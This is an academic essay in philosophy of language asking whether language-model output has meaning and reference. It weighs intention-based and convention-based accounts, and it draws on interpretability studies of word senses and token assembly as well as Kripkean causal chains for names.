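It cannot all be true that chatbot output is meaningful, that meaning requires a speaker's intentions, and that chatbots lack those intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, with their "Whole Hog" thesis, reject the third. Stone and Stojnić object that this leaves us without any account of what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be. They reject the second claim, which they regard as an assumption drawn from the human case. Instead of intentions, they require conventional linguistic forms with the right causal history, used in a discourse that is coherent in the right way.

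### The doctor's message

Stone and Stojnić argue that the requirement is wrong even for people, using cases in which someone's words mean something other than what the person intended. The doctor who pointed at Room 9 had one patient in mind, but the instructions concerned another. In another case, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a school-age child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who carries out a test on a patient at four. Stone and Stojnić say that the nurse can claim to have followed instructions, and that it would be bizarre to call the meaning of the message an illusion. They think the nurse understood what the sentence expressed, despite being wrong about what the doctor meant.

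A defender of intentions can reasonably reply that the doctor did intend to write English, to use "test" as the English word, and to remind somebody of something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require a speaker to latch on to the conventions of a language, and the doctor had done so before choosing the wrong recipient. The case refutes the view that a sentence means whatever its speaker has in mind, but it leaves open whether a sentence can mean something when no speaker had anything in mind.

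The defender can also dispute what the message meant. Perhaps it was about the child's test, and the nurse had good reason to misunderstand it. The nurse could still fairly complain, because the doctor was careless and people are responsible for how others reasonably interpret their messages. A fair complaint therefore doesn't establish whether the message was about the patient.

A better test would leave out the intention. Suppose the doctor's phone, unlocked in a coat pocket, sends the nurse one of its ready-made replies, "Yes, go ahead". The doctor has not told the nurse anything, yet it seems natural to say that the message gave permission by mistake. Gibberish could not have misled the nurse in this way. A defender of the objection will point out that someone at the phone company wrote the phrase for people to use. That is true, but it changes the requirement, because nobody now has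 to intend the particular message.

Defenders and critics of intentionalism by this point disagree less than they seem to. *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism* (Harris 2016) defends intentions against earlier work by Stone and Ernie Lepore, but describes how a conventionalist can allow a small role for them. When a sentence has several meanings, the speaker may only need to intend to use one convention, which then fixes what the sentence contributes. For the doctor's message, this would be an intention to use the English word "test". That intention doesn't specify a patient, a child or a time.

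*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's output can have meaning and truth-value through its designers' intentions. Stone and Stojnić object that no designer decides what a chatbot's sentences express. That doesn't settle the matter, because a designer can intend the output to be English without deciding what any of it will be. But appealing to designers' intentions makes meaning depend on something that seems irrelevant to it. Suppose a company had built the same system to fill blank spaces in page layouts and regarded the output as decoration. If a visitor typed in a question and the system produced "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it would be strange to say that the sentence was meaningless because the company intended only decoration. Someone who shares that reaction has to find another basis for the meaning.

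### Founding a convention and following it

Grindrod takes a more general reply from the philosopher Emma Borg, who argued in 2008 that speakers' intentions might be needed to establish linguistic conventions but not each time someone uses them. Someone first uses a sign with a certain intention, others adopt the practice, and it becomes a convention. Even if this fully explained how words got their meanings, it would not show what a later user must do to follow the convention.

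Grice's traffic light illustrates this. A red lamp would mean nothing if people hadn't wanted to regulate traffic. Once the practice exists, a red lamp means that drivers must stop, even at three in the morning when everyone involved in setting it up is asleep.

Much of the evidence for putting intentions first concerns how linguistic meaning gets established. Simons (2018), in *Convention, Intention and the Conversational Record*, argues from the way children acquire language that communicative intentions are more basic than linguistic conventions. Harris points to communication without any conventions, as when a traveller who doesn't speak the local language mimes drinking. If the traveller succeeds, then intention and inference can be enough for communication without convention. But neither kind of case shows that convention alone could never be enough to give a sentence its meaning.

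Harris's thesis is about communicative acts, the things speakers do that their addressees must interpret correctly if communication is to take place. One can agree that every such act depends on an intention, and conclude that a chatbot never performs one, without settling whether the sentence it outputs has its English meaning. Borg's wider view gives a reason to separate the two questions. Borg holds that sentences have literal contents that come from their words and structure, and that what a speaker communicates may be something else. In an example from the philosopher Charles Travis, someone who wants milk for tea is told that there is milk in the fridge and finds only a puddle on the shelf. Borg, in an interview with Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, says that the sentence was literally true, although it failed to convey what the tea drinker needed.

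Given the distinction between founding and following, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise does not follow directly from Grice's reduction. They need a separate reason to think that each occurrence requires its producer to have attitudes, and their argument from arbitrariness was meant to provide one. The distinction does not prove that following requires no intentions, however. Grindrod acknowledges that each use may require them, as in Saul Kripke's theory of names, where a later speaker must intend to use a name with the same reference as earlier speakers did.

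### What Lewis's account asks of a user

Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on what a convention is. The standard account comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who starts from situations in which people do better by acting in the same way and have several equally good ways to choose from. It matters that all drivers in a country keep to one side of the road, but not which side. As Harris reports Lewis's later version, a group has a convention of doing one thing by doing another (such as talking about science by using the word "science") when it is common knowledge in the group that:

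- members regularly do it this way, and truly believe that they do;
- they generally prefer this way to other ways;
- their beliefs about the regularity give them a reason to continue it;
- some other way would have served them just as well, as the German word "Wissenschaft" would have done.

Common knowledge means, roughly, that everyone knows these things, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

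These conditions determine when a convention exists in a group. They explain why people keep using "science" for science, and English would still meet them if there were no chatbots. They don't require the producer of each English expression to meet them, so they don't require a language model to have beliefs, preferences and knowledge of other people's knowledge before its output can be English. Similarly, the beliefs and preferences of French drivers make the right the correct side of the road in France, and a driverless car that keeps to the right there is on the correct side.

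A two-year-old who says "doggy wet" has no views about alternatives to English and doesn't know what everyone knows that everyone knows, but we still take the words to have meaning. Lewis's conditions for a convention may be too strong even for adults. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that an isolated people might believe theirs was the only possible language, and their words would still be conventional. Harris considers many of the objections to Lewis decisive, but notes that the main rival theories still treat conventions as solutions to coordination problems.

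The account does imply that somebody must sustain the convention. A group consisting only of chatbots could have conventions in Lewis's sense only if the chatbots had the relevant beliefs and preferences. But the conventions of English exist whether or not a chatbot that uses English has these attitudes, because hundreds of millions of people already sustain them. It is less clear what a user of a language must do for a convention to apply to it if it doesn't help to sustain that convention.

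### Testing the chess comparison

Stone and Stojnić answer that a chatbot need only act in accord with the conventions, and they compare it to a chess program. The program carries out calculations that lead to legal and sometimes creative moves. It doesn't follow the rules intentionally, but we are still right to interpret its output as moves in chess.

The comparison does show that conventional rules can give something a status even if whatever produced it had no intention. It is also better than the traffic light in one respect, because someone decided in advance what each signal would be for, whereas a chess program can produce a move that no person has ever considered. Programmers wrote the rules of chess into the program, and nobody writes the rules of English into a chatbot, but this difference doesn't seem essential. The small model that learned Othello from written records of games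 received no rules either, and if someone connected it to a board and played against it, its predictions would serve as moves just as well.

Accord with the rules is not enough to make something a move, even in chess. If a cat knocks a pawn two squares forward, the result matches a legal move, but the cat has not opened the game. A chess program's output does count as a move, presumably because it depends on the position and the rules, and because the players have set the program up as an opponent. The ant on the beach is like the cat, so Stone and Stojnić need a chatbot's output to depend in a similar way on the conventions of English. They do require a causal history of the right kind, and this requirement, more than accord, excludes the ant.

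"Accord" is also ambiguous. Lewis held that the convention behind a language is one of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to say only what is true in the language and hearers believe them accordingly. Lies violate this convention but are still meaningful. If a chatbot's output had to accord with it, false output might not count as English, and Stone and Stojnić want to be able to criticise chatbots for saying false things. They must therefore mean accord with the rules that pair forms with meanings. The comparison with chess is misleading here, because moving a bishop like a knight is not a legal move, whereas a false sentence is still a proper sentence of the language.

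Most importantly, the rules of chess settle what a move does to the game, but the move doesn't have to be about anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can therefore accept the whole comparison and still ask how a status under rules could give a sentence a truth condition. The reply has to be that linguistic conventions, unlike the rules of chess, pair words with things in the world, so whatever counts as the English word "Madrid" has a reference. This is plausible, but chess provides no evidence for it, so it needs a separate argument.

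### What granting the distinction leaves open

Suppose intentions were necessary only to establish the conventions of English, and a chatbot doesn't have to share the attitudes that sustain them. We would still need to know what makes its output a use of those conventions. Matching English sentences doesn't seem to be enough, since a parrot living among English speakers can do that too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, including the statistical patterns in the text, a model trained on English* would have the same weights as one trained on English and would produce the same strings. Nothing inside the model would then determine whether those strings had English or English* meanings.

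They use this case to deny that a model's output is causally sensitive to whether people can understand it. That would not show that the output has no meaning, because an externalist expects facts outside the model to determine whether it does. The English model learned from text that people had written in English, and the other model did not. But an externalist who appeals to this history has to explain which histories count, without reintroducing an intention to continue them. The externalist would have to show that the model's history makes its strings English words, and that those words keep their connection with Madrid when a machine produces them.

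Even then, expressions like "that bottle" would remain difficult. A hearer faced with a row of bottles seems to need to know which one the speaker had in mind to understand the phrase. Borg tells Mölder that such cases were a worry for the view that sentences have literal contents of their own. The convention for "that" doesn't specify a bottle, so following it perfectly may still leave the reference undetermined.

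## Showing that the output consists of words

Suppose a chatbot outputs "He noticed a weird racket in the closet". English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment and one for a noise. The first came from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, through the names of games in French and Latin, and the second began in Middle English as an imitation of a noise. Before we can ask which of them the output contains, we need to know that it contains a word at all, and not just six letters in a row.

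The letters in a chatbot's output can't show whether it consists of words. Stone and Stojnić point out that people still use a word when they misspell or mispronounce it, so the standard form isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because "capital" and "Capitol" sound the same. Cappelen argued in 1999 that shape is enough, since a person who finds a random inscription that matches an English sentence can hold it up to convey what the sentence means. On that view, a chatbot's output obviously consists of words, and so does the ant's track. Stojnić (2021), in *Just Words*, replies that the person can get the message across even if the inscription contains no words. That seems right, since a person can also tell a friend that it is raining by holding up an umbrella.

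### Intention or selection

The philosopher David Kaplan held that a speaker's intention determines which word they utter, and that sound, spelling and accent are only evidence of that intention. On his view, a person who means to write "affect" and writes "effect" has written "affect" and misspelled it. To have such an intention, the person must have picked up the word from others who already had it. Kaplan later conceded an exception: a mere grunt doesn't count as "dog", even if the speaker was trying to say "dog". If Kaplan is right, a system without intentions never produces a word, however fluent it seems.

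On Stojnić's rival view, which word a person utters depends on which item the person's mental lexicon supplied and where that item came from. The mental lexicon is the part of long-term memory that stores words, with information about their meaning and grammar. Psychologists' models of speech production differ in detail, but they agree on roughly these stages:

1. The speaker forms a message that is not yet in words.
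2. The message activates items in the mental lexicon, and the activation spreads to related items. The concept of a dog activates "dog", but also "cat" and "bone". The most active item wins, a step known as lexical selection.
3. The production system works out the form of the word, including any endings, and puts its sounds in order.
4. It turns the sounds into instructions for the mouth, and the speaker articulates them.

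Different slips occur at each stage. Someone who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has selected the right words but swapped two sounds at the third stage. Someone who says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" has usually made the error at the second stage, because a related word was more active than the intended one.

Kaplan's view implies that this second speaker uttered "racket" and mispronounced it very badly. It is much more natural to say that the speaker uttered "bat", just as someone who reaches for a racket and picks up a bat has picked up a bat. A defender of Kaplan could suggest that the speaker also had an unnoticed intention to say "bat", but Stojnić finds this implausible, since "bat" is the word that came out despite the speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić add the case of a trivia contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family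 Felidae". The contestant loses the point even if everyone realises it was a slip. The sentence is false, so it must contain the word "rats" with its ordinary meaning.

These slips show that a speaker's intention doesn't determine which word comes out. Like the doctor's message to the nurse, they leave open whether a word can occur without any intention, because each speaker intended to say something in English. Miller offers a further argument in *Words Without Intentions* that intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient.

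Suppose two people say "My grandmother lied" when they mean that she died. One selected "lied" by mistake, while the other selected "died" but mispronounced it. On Stojnić's view they uttered different words, although the words sounded the same. Even a grunt can be an utterance of "dog" if the speaker selected "dog". Stojnić accepts this and says the audience merely has trouble finding out which word it was. If this view is right, we have to look at how a chatbot produced its text to tell whether the text consists of words.

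### Tracing an item to a coining

Selection explains how one speaker can use the same word twice, but different speakers have different lexicons. Stojnić connects these lexicons through the history of each word. Somebody coins a word, perhaps casually, as in saying that a prisoner "houdinied his way out". Others who take it up store it in their own lexicons and pass it on. On this account, two utterances are of the same word if and only if the items selected in producing them go back through such chains to the same coining.

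Form and meaning are not enough to identify a word without this history. In Mbabaram, an Australian language, the word for a dog is "dog". English and Mbabaram speakers use the same form with the same meaning, but these are different words because they arose independently.

This account looks promising for language models, which got their "racket" from texts in which people used the English words. But the same paper denies that parrots and recording devices utter words. A parrot lacks a human mental lexicon and language faculty, and merely repeating a sound doesn't put a word into anyone's lexicon. Taken literally, this reason excludes language models too. To apply the account to chatbots, Stone and Stojnić must show that something in a model functions as a lexicon, even if not a human one.

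### Two vectors for one spelling

Their candidate is the model's contextual vectors. Early in training, the vectors for different occurrences of "racket" differ only by small random amounts. As training improves the model's predictions of nearby text, it pushes the vectors for some occurrences towards predicting "serve" and "fault" and those for others towards "din" and "banging". A model forms a lexical entry through many tiny adjustments, whereas a child can form one very quickly.

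A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how context separates the two words. Let the input vector for "racket" be (1, 1), for "tennis" (3, 0) and for "loud" (0, 3). Suppose that one layer of the model builds a new vector for "racket" by giving a weight of 0.4 to its own vector and 0.6 to its neighbour's:

- "tennis racket": 0.4 × (1, 1) + 0.6 × (3, 0) = (2.2, 0.4)
- "loud racket": 0.4 × (1, 1) + 0.6 × (0, 3) = (0.4, 2.2)

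A real model uses vectors with hundreds or thousands of numbers, computes the weights anew for each text, and transforms the vectors through many layers. But the example shows how the same input can lead to different internal states for the two words. The states also have different effects if a high first number makes "strings" a more probable continuation and a high second number does the same for "outside".

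The example does not show that either state has meaning. Nothing in the numbers 2.2 and 0.4 has to do with sport, and the same arithmetic could apply to musical notes. This may not matter for the question of which word occurs. On the account Stone and Stojnić defend, an item belongs to a particular word because of its connections and history, not because of information stored in the item itself.

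A more serious difficulty is that the same word can have different vectors in different contexts. If the neighbour is "wooden", with the vector (2.5, 0.5), the result is (1.9, 0.7). This is a third vector, yet "wooden racket" and "tennis racket" contain the same word. An item in the model's lexicon would therefore have to be something like a region containing the vectors for one word, rather than a single vector. We need evidence that such regions exist and affect what the model does.

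### Evidence about word senses

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an ambiguous word always gets one vector. In the example above, this is true of (1, 1) but not of the vectors that the model computes from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the same problem for the name "Muhammad", which millions of people share. If a model has just one vector for the name, and a famous boxer is the main source of that vector, then the output would refer to the boxer even in a message to another Muhammad about his credit score.

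Experiments confirm that real models separate the senses. *ICA Lens* (2026) followed four occurrences of "bank" in one paragraph through GPT-2 Small, two about money and two about a river. All four started from the same input vector and moved apart in later layers. A mixture of components separated them, and the paper warns against reading the components for the river cases as a single "river bank" feature, because they reflect the scene more generally. Some of the separation may therefore come from the topic rather than the word.

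Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested three models with 117 million, 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. After checking each model separately, they kept 156 to 167 pairs of sentences for words like "bank", whose meanings are unrelated, and 86 to 94 for words like "mouse", whose newer meaning grew out of the old one. In all three models, the vectors for a word's two senses differed most in the middle layers and became somewhat more alike in the late layers, while the predictions of the next token differed most at the end. To test whether the vectors caused the predictions, they copied a vector from one sentence into the same position in the other and let the model continue. The late-layer vectors determined the output, even though they were more alike than those in the middle layers.

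This is better evidence than a difference between vectors alone, because an item that nothing else in the system uses could hardly count as selected. However, the study kept only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed clearly, so it shows how models separate senses but not how often. Some pairs are also weak tests, because these models compute a word's vector only from the text up to that word. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the words that indicate the sense of "bank" come after it, so they can't affect its vector.

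The objection still has some force when the context doesn't show which meaning is intended. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) studied artificial homonyms, which are made-up words that each combine two ordinary words. In neutral sentences, the vectors for these homonyms were closer to those of the more frequent of the two words. The name "Muhammad" alone might likewise get a vector close to the boxer's, but a conversation about one customer's credit score is not a neutral context.

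All this evidence concerns words that a model reads, whereas lexical selection is about words that a speaker produces. A model generates "racket" from the vector at the previous position, since "racket" gets its own contextual vector only once it is part of the text. The model's vocabulary also has a single entry for the spelling, so competition between entries can't decide between the two words spelled "racket". If anything does, it is the vector that made "racket" probable, which will normally differ after "She restrung her tennis" and after "The neighbours made a dreadful". This is still a kind of selection, but it is less like the human process than the comparison of vectors with lexical entries suggests.

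### Evidence about assembling tokens

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection from tokens is right that tokens are often not units of meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that Llama 2, a model from Meta, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It receives "Hawaii" as two tokens but "hawaii" as four. To test the objection, we need to find out whether the model can put the words back together.

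In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found that it usually can. (Guy Kaplan is a computer scientist, not the philosopher.) They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens among them, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy from the vector at the last token. For words of three or more tokens, accuracy reached only 61% from the vector at the second-to-last token. This suggests that the model detects when a word is complete, not just that certain tokens often occur together.

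They also tested whether the model could identify particular words. When they split a word that is normally one token, such as "cats", into "ca" and "ts", the vector at the last piece matched the whole word in at least one layer in 93.2% of cases. For words that always consist of several tokens, they inserted the last token's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model wrote out 77.4% of these words in full, using a vector from at least one layer, so a single internal state was enough to make it produce a whole word. It never wrote out the other 22.6% correctly, so its inner lexicon may have gaps.

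Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how models combine the pieces of a split word. Llama 2 does this mostly in an early layer, in two steps. The attention mechanism, which passes information between positions, brings a signal from the earlier token to the last one. A second component then combines it with the vector already there. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". When they copied the attention signal from "poor" into "error", the model's final state resembled the one for "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this change closed 53% of the gap between the unaltered state and the state for the other word. They found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested.

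Sometimes the assembly fails. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". But when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Stone and Stojnić accept that a malfunction can result in an output that contains a different word from the one it seems to contain, or no word at all. They think such cases threaten the account no more than human slips do.

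These results answer the objection that the information is lost. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could point out that the model has recovered only which strings are words, not what they mean, but this step requires no more than that. A better reason for caution is that Busigin and Pinter tested only words that also exist as single tokens, which excludes many technical terms and names.

The two studies disagree about how far the process resembles looking up a word. Kaplan and colleagues describe the model as retrieving words from an inner lexicon, although a "soft" one that combines several vectors. When Busigin and Pinter gradually turned up the component that combines the pieces, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude that the model composes the word rather than retrieving a stored entry. In some models of human speech, by contrast, only the winning item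 passes on its activation, though in others the later stages can begin before selection is complete. The identity of a word doesn't seem to depend on whether the process has a sharp threshold, provided that the state it reaches is specific to that word and affects the output. Someone who thinks that selection requires a clear winner could still deny that a language model selects words.

### Whether sensitivity to grammar is enough

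Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives a way to show that output consists of words without relying on a lexicon or a history of coinings. It uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, roughly the act of uttering words as words of a language, whether or not one understands them. For Green, a speaker performs this act if they produce the utterance in a way that is sensitive to its grammar. Someone who doesn't know what the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" means can still say it, aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and the speaker may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that settles in the shape of the same letters doesn't form words, because the sentence's grammar played no part in producing the pattern.

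Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words carry their standard meanings. This argument is attractive partly because it covers words like "not" and "every" as easily as names.

Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that Green leaves out part of Austin's definition. Austin says the speaker must utter the words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to require an intention to speak the language. A speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" has not uttered the word. Koch also borrows a case from the philosopher John Searle, in which an American soldier captured by Italian troops tries to pass as a German by reciting the one line of German he knows. On Koch's view, the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends to produce a German sentence. If models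 have no intentions, as Green and Koch both assume, they perform no phatic acts.

These examples don't establish the requirement. Green can already exclude the cough, since English grammar had no part in causing it. If the soldier had learned the line at school and believed it was Dutch, he would intend to produce a Dutch sentence, but the words would still be German. Koch's own causal argument also allows a model's design to replace the intentions with which people keep using a name for the same thing. If design can replace those intentions, it could presumably also make the output belong to English.

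Koch has a better objection. Suppose a competent English speaker invents the name "Buguhajorishka", and someone the speaker has never heard of really has that name. The speaker doesn't refer to that person by using the name, even if the grammar is faultless. Grammar treats one name much like another, so it can't link a use of a name to its bearer. It also can't distinguish the two words spelled "racket", because both are nouns that fit into the same places in a sentence. Sensitivity to grammar helps distinguish a chatbot's output from patterns in dust, but it doesn't determine which word a part of that output is.

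That requires a history, which the parrot also has. But the parrot, as Stojnić describes it, only mimics a sound, while the model has states that distinguish words from nonwords, separate words with the same spelling, and help determine what comes next. If selection and history settle which word a person utters, then anyone who holds that only a human mental lexicon can do the selecting needs a further argument.

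## Tracing reference through chains of use

Suppose a chatbot outputs a sentence containing "Peano", and the string's history makes it a name rather than just five letters. We still need to know why the name stands for Giuseppe Peano, an Italian mathematician who died long before anyone built a language model.

According to a theory that goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the description its users connect with it. On this theory, a system that knows nothing can't refer to anybody. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues against the theory with the story of Martha, who has lived in isolation and first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Martha can now ask who Obama is and whether he is still alive. Her questions are about Obama, although her only belief about him is false.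 Some philosophers still defend refined versions of the description theory, but cases like Martha's have persuaded many that part of what links a name to its bearer lies outside the speaker's head.

### Naming, passing on and intending

The best-known account of that link comes from Saul Kripke's lectures *Naming and Necessity*. It has three steps:

1. Somebody gives a thing a name, either in its presence, as parents name a baby, or by a description, as in "let 'Alfred' be the name of whoever buys the first copy of this book".
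2. Other people pick up the name and pass it on.
3. Someone further along this chain uses the name and thereby refers to the thing at its start.

In Kripke's example, a speaker once heard of Richard Feynman in a marketplace. The speaker knows that Feynman is a famous physicist but could not tell him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, and has forgotten who mentioned him. The speaker can still refer to Feynman, because the name came through a chain of uses that goes back to Feynman himself.

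Kripke adds a condition to the second step, that whoever receives a name must intend, on learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. Suppose he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark. When he then calls "Napoleon" at feeding time, he is calling the aardvark. A causal chain still runs from the emperor to the call, because he would not have chosen the name if people had not talked about the emperor. But the chain is not enough to make the name refer to the emperor, since the aardvark's owner lacks the reference-preserving intention.

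A language model's use of a name is causally linked to earlier uses, but the model may lack the intention to refer to the same thing as earlier speakers. The man in Kripke's example who names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" also lacks this intention, because he intends to refer to the aardvark instead. The model may lack it because it has no intentions at all.

Words for kinds of thing seem to work in a similar way. Kripke imagines people introducing "gold" for the substance that almost all the items in some sample consist of. Nobody present has to know what gold is made of. Hilary Putnam supported a similar view with a story about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Even before anyone knew any chemistry, our word "water" referred to H₂O and theirs referred to XYZ. The speakers' beliefs were alike, so they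 could not account for the difference.

Putnam also described a division of linguistic labour. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the sentence is false. The word refers to beeches whoever says it, because ordinary speakers rely on the people who can recognise the trees. A chatbot that has never seen a tree is no worse off in this respect than many city dwellers. However, city dwellers defer to experts, meaning by "beech" whatever tree the experts mean, and it is unclear whether a model does this.

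### The argument from histories of use

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply these ideas to language models. In their main example, Luke, a logic student, has read a one-sentence article about Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Since the message is false, the name must refer to Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail would not be about anybody.

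Suppose a model learns from the article Luke read and outputs the same false sentence. A sceptic will say that the model received only forms, and that a form does not determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that those forms have histories. People wrote "Peano" in the texts the model learned from as a name for Peano, and a history of this kind fixed the reference in Luke's case, although he knew almost nothing about that history. The same histories may therefore fix the reference of the model's word, whether or not the model has access to them.

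They say "may" deliberately, because they claim only to have removed an obstacle and leave open whether the model's use of "Peano" goes back to Peano through the right kind of chain. In the preprint, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) instead asked whether the model belongs to a linguistic community that uses the name for Peano. The published wording is better because it concerns the history of the use rather than the status of the user, and a use could have the right history even if its producer belonged to no community.

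Their evidence that models belong is that models converse in apparently ordinary ways. They acknowledge that this evidence is not decisive, but it also seems to be the wrong kind, since Luke got onto the chain by reading one sentence, not by conversing well about Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether speakers need a certain intention in order to refer. On one version of this requirement, they must intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, which Luke's case rules out. On a more modest version, they must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in the community has made it refer to. If this meant thinking explicitly about communities and reference, hardly anyone would qualify. It could instead mean having an implicit grasp of oneself as one speaker among others, as we think small children do. Luke has this lightweight intention and ants don't. They call language models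 a much harder case and leave it undecided.

The last example is Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it to send messages, such as "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably agree that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. The example suggests that someone whose only contact with the world is through text can still refer to things in it. It does not show that reference is possible without intentions, because Izzy is human and presumably has many.

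### Letting design replace the intention

Koch tries to close this gap, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states like ours. The argument starts from an ambiguity in Kripke's condition. Kripke might be asking for a positive intention to use the name as others do, or only for the absence of an intention to use it differently. He might also be asking for this when a speaker learns the name or every time the speaker uses it. Koch's verdicts are as follows:

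| What the speaker has | On learning the name | On using it later |
|---|---|---|
| An intention to refer to a particular person | Too strong | Too strong |
| An intention to refer to whoever others use the name for | People need this | Too strong |
| No intention to depart from others' use | Not enough | Enough |

On Koch's view, a speaker needs no further intention to keep a name's reference in later use. This is plausible, because people mostly use names automatically, and someone who mentions Obama does not also resolve to mean the same man as everybody else. A later intention to use the name differently is enough to change its reference, so a speaker could decide next year to call an aardvark "Obama". This answers critics who have objected that the view gives speakers control over a name only when they first hear it.

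A model without intentions has none that conflict with other people's use, so it automatically meets the condition for later use, but it must still meet the condition for learning a name. Koch accepts that nobody joins a chain just by starting to produce a name, and that something has to ensure continuity between earlier and later uses. An intention does this in people, while design does it in language models, because developers build them to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. Koch thinks Kripke could agree, because the intention was meant to exclude cases like the aardvark, and building a system in which such cases don't occur also excludes them.

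The model borrows reference mainly in pretraining, when it learns from text by people who are already links in chains leading back to Obama or Peano. A name can also reach a chatbot through a user's message. Most chatbots don't learn permanently from such messages, so they borrow the reference only for that conversation.

Koch extends the conclusion from names to kind words like "water" and "tiger", because users inherit both in the same way. The conclusion also covers what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, whose application depends on a sample. Something is water, for instance, if it is the same liquid as that in certain actual samples. The samples don't have to belong to a natural kind, so paradigm terms can include social words such as "money" and "point guard".

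### What "just the same way" can mean

Green, whose own proposal relies on sensitivity to grammar, objects that models do not apply words exactly as people do. Models build vectors from statistics about where words occur, which is apparently not how people learn to speak. They also can't do everything that people do with words. A training text might record someone looking at a beach ball and calling it red, but a model that can't see can't describe a ball in front of it. Other texts record apologies and warnings, which a model may be unable to make.

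Koch answers that the claim concerned what developers build models to do, not the mechanism inside them. A model can continue human uses of words by very different means. As for apologies and sight, a person who could never apologise or warn anyone could still refer to Peano, and the causal theory was always meant to cover speakers who could not recognise the things they name.

This is a good answer to Green's examples, but it is still unclear what using a word in the same way means. If it includes using the word for the same thing, Koch's premise already contains the conclusion. If it means only putting the word in the same places in sentences, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people on Twin Earth put "water" in the same places as we do but refer to a different substance.

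Koch could avoid this choice by assuming only that reference normally continues unless something interrupts it. The model outputs "Peano" because people wrote "Peano" in texts about him, and nobody has given the name a new bearer in between. Under that assumption, this would be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to him.

### Whether the intention makes the link or protects it

Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, does not accept that reference carries on by default. Ostertag notes that Kripke avoided causal vocabulary when describing how a name passes from one person to the next, and takes the speaker's intention to be part of the link. A speaker's "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person who taught the speaker the name referred to Nixon, and because the speaker intends to refer to the same man. On this reading, a system does not join the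 chain merely by never deviating from earlier use. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, and so appeals to designers' intentions instead.

The aardvark case doesn't settle this disagreement. The aardvark's owner lacks the intention to preserve the reference and also intends to change it, so either fact could explain why "Napoleon" no longer refers to the emperor. We need a case with neither intention. A woman might pick up the name "Feynman" from a radio playing in the background without noticing that she has learned it. Years later a quizmaster asks for a famous physicist, and the name comes to her. Her answer surely refers to Feynman, although she formed no intention when she picked up the name. This favours Koch, but only up to a point, because she is generally ready to use words as other people do, and a defender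 of Kripke's condition can say that this readiness was enough. The question is then whether training can give a model something similar without giving it a mind.

The parrot is also a problem for Koch. Like a model, a parrot that has learned to say "Napoleon" has no conflicting intention, and the way it learns ensures that it goes on as before. But the parrot continues only a sound, while a model continues much more of the practice, producing "Napoleon" in connection with Waterloo and Elba and in answer to questions about who ruled France. If continuity of use is what matters, the model has it and the parrot doesn't. But Koch would then need to say which continuities count, and his appeal to design doesn't tell us.

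Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the proposal that deference can take the place of intentions. In one of their examples, Sita overhears somebody say "A bat is stuck in the window" and doesn't know whether the speaker meant an animal or a piece of sports equipment. When someone later asks her what she heard, she replies, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report means whatever the first speaker's sentence meant, and the first speaker's intention determined that, so her deference still depends on somebody else's intention.

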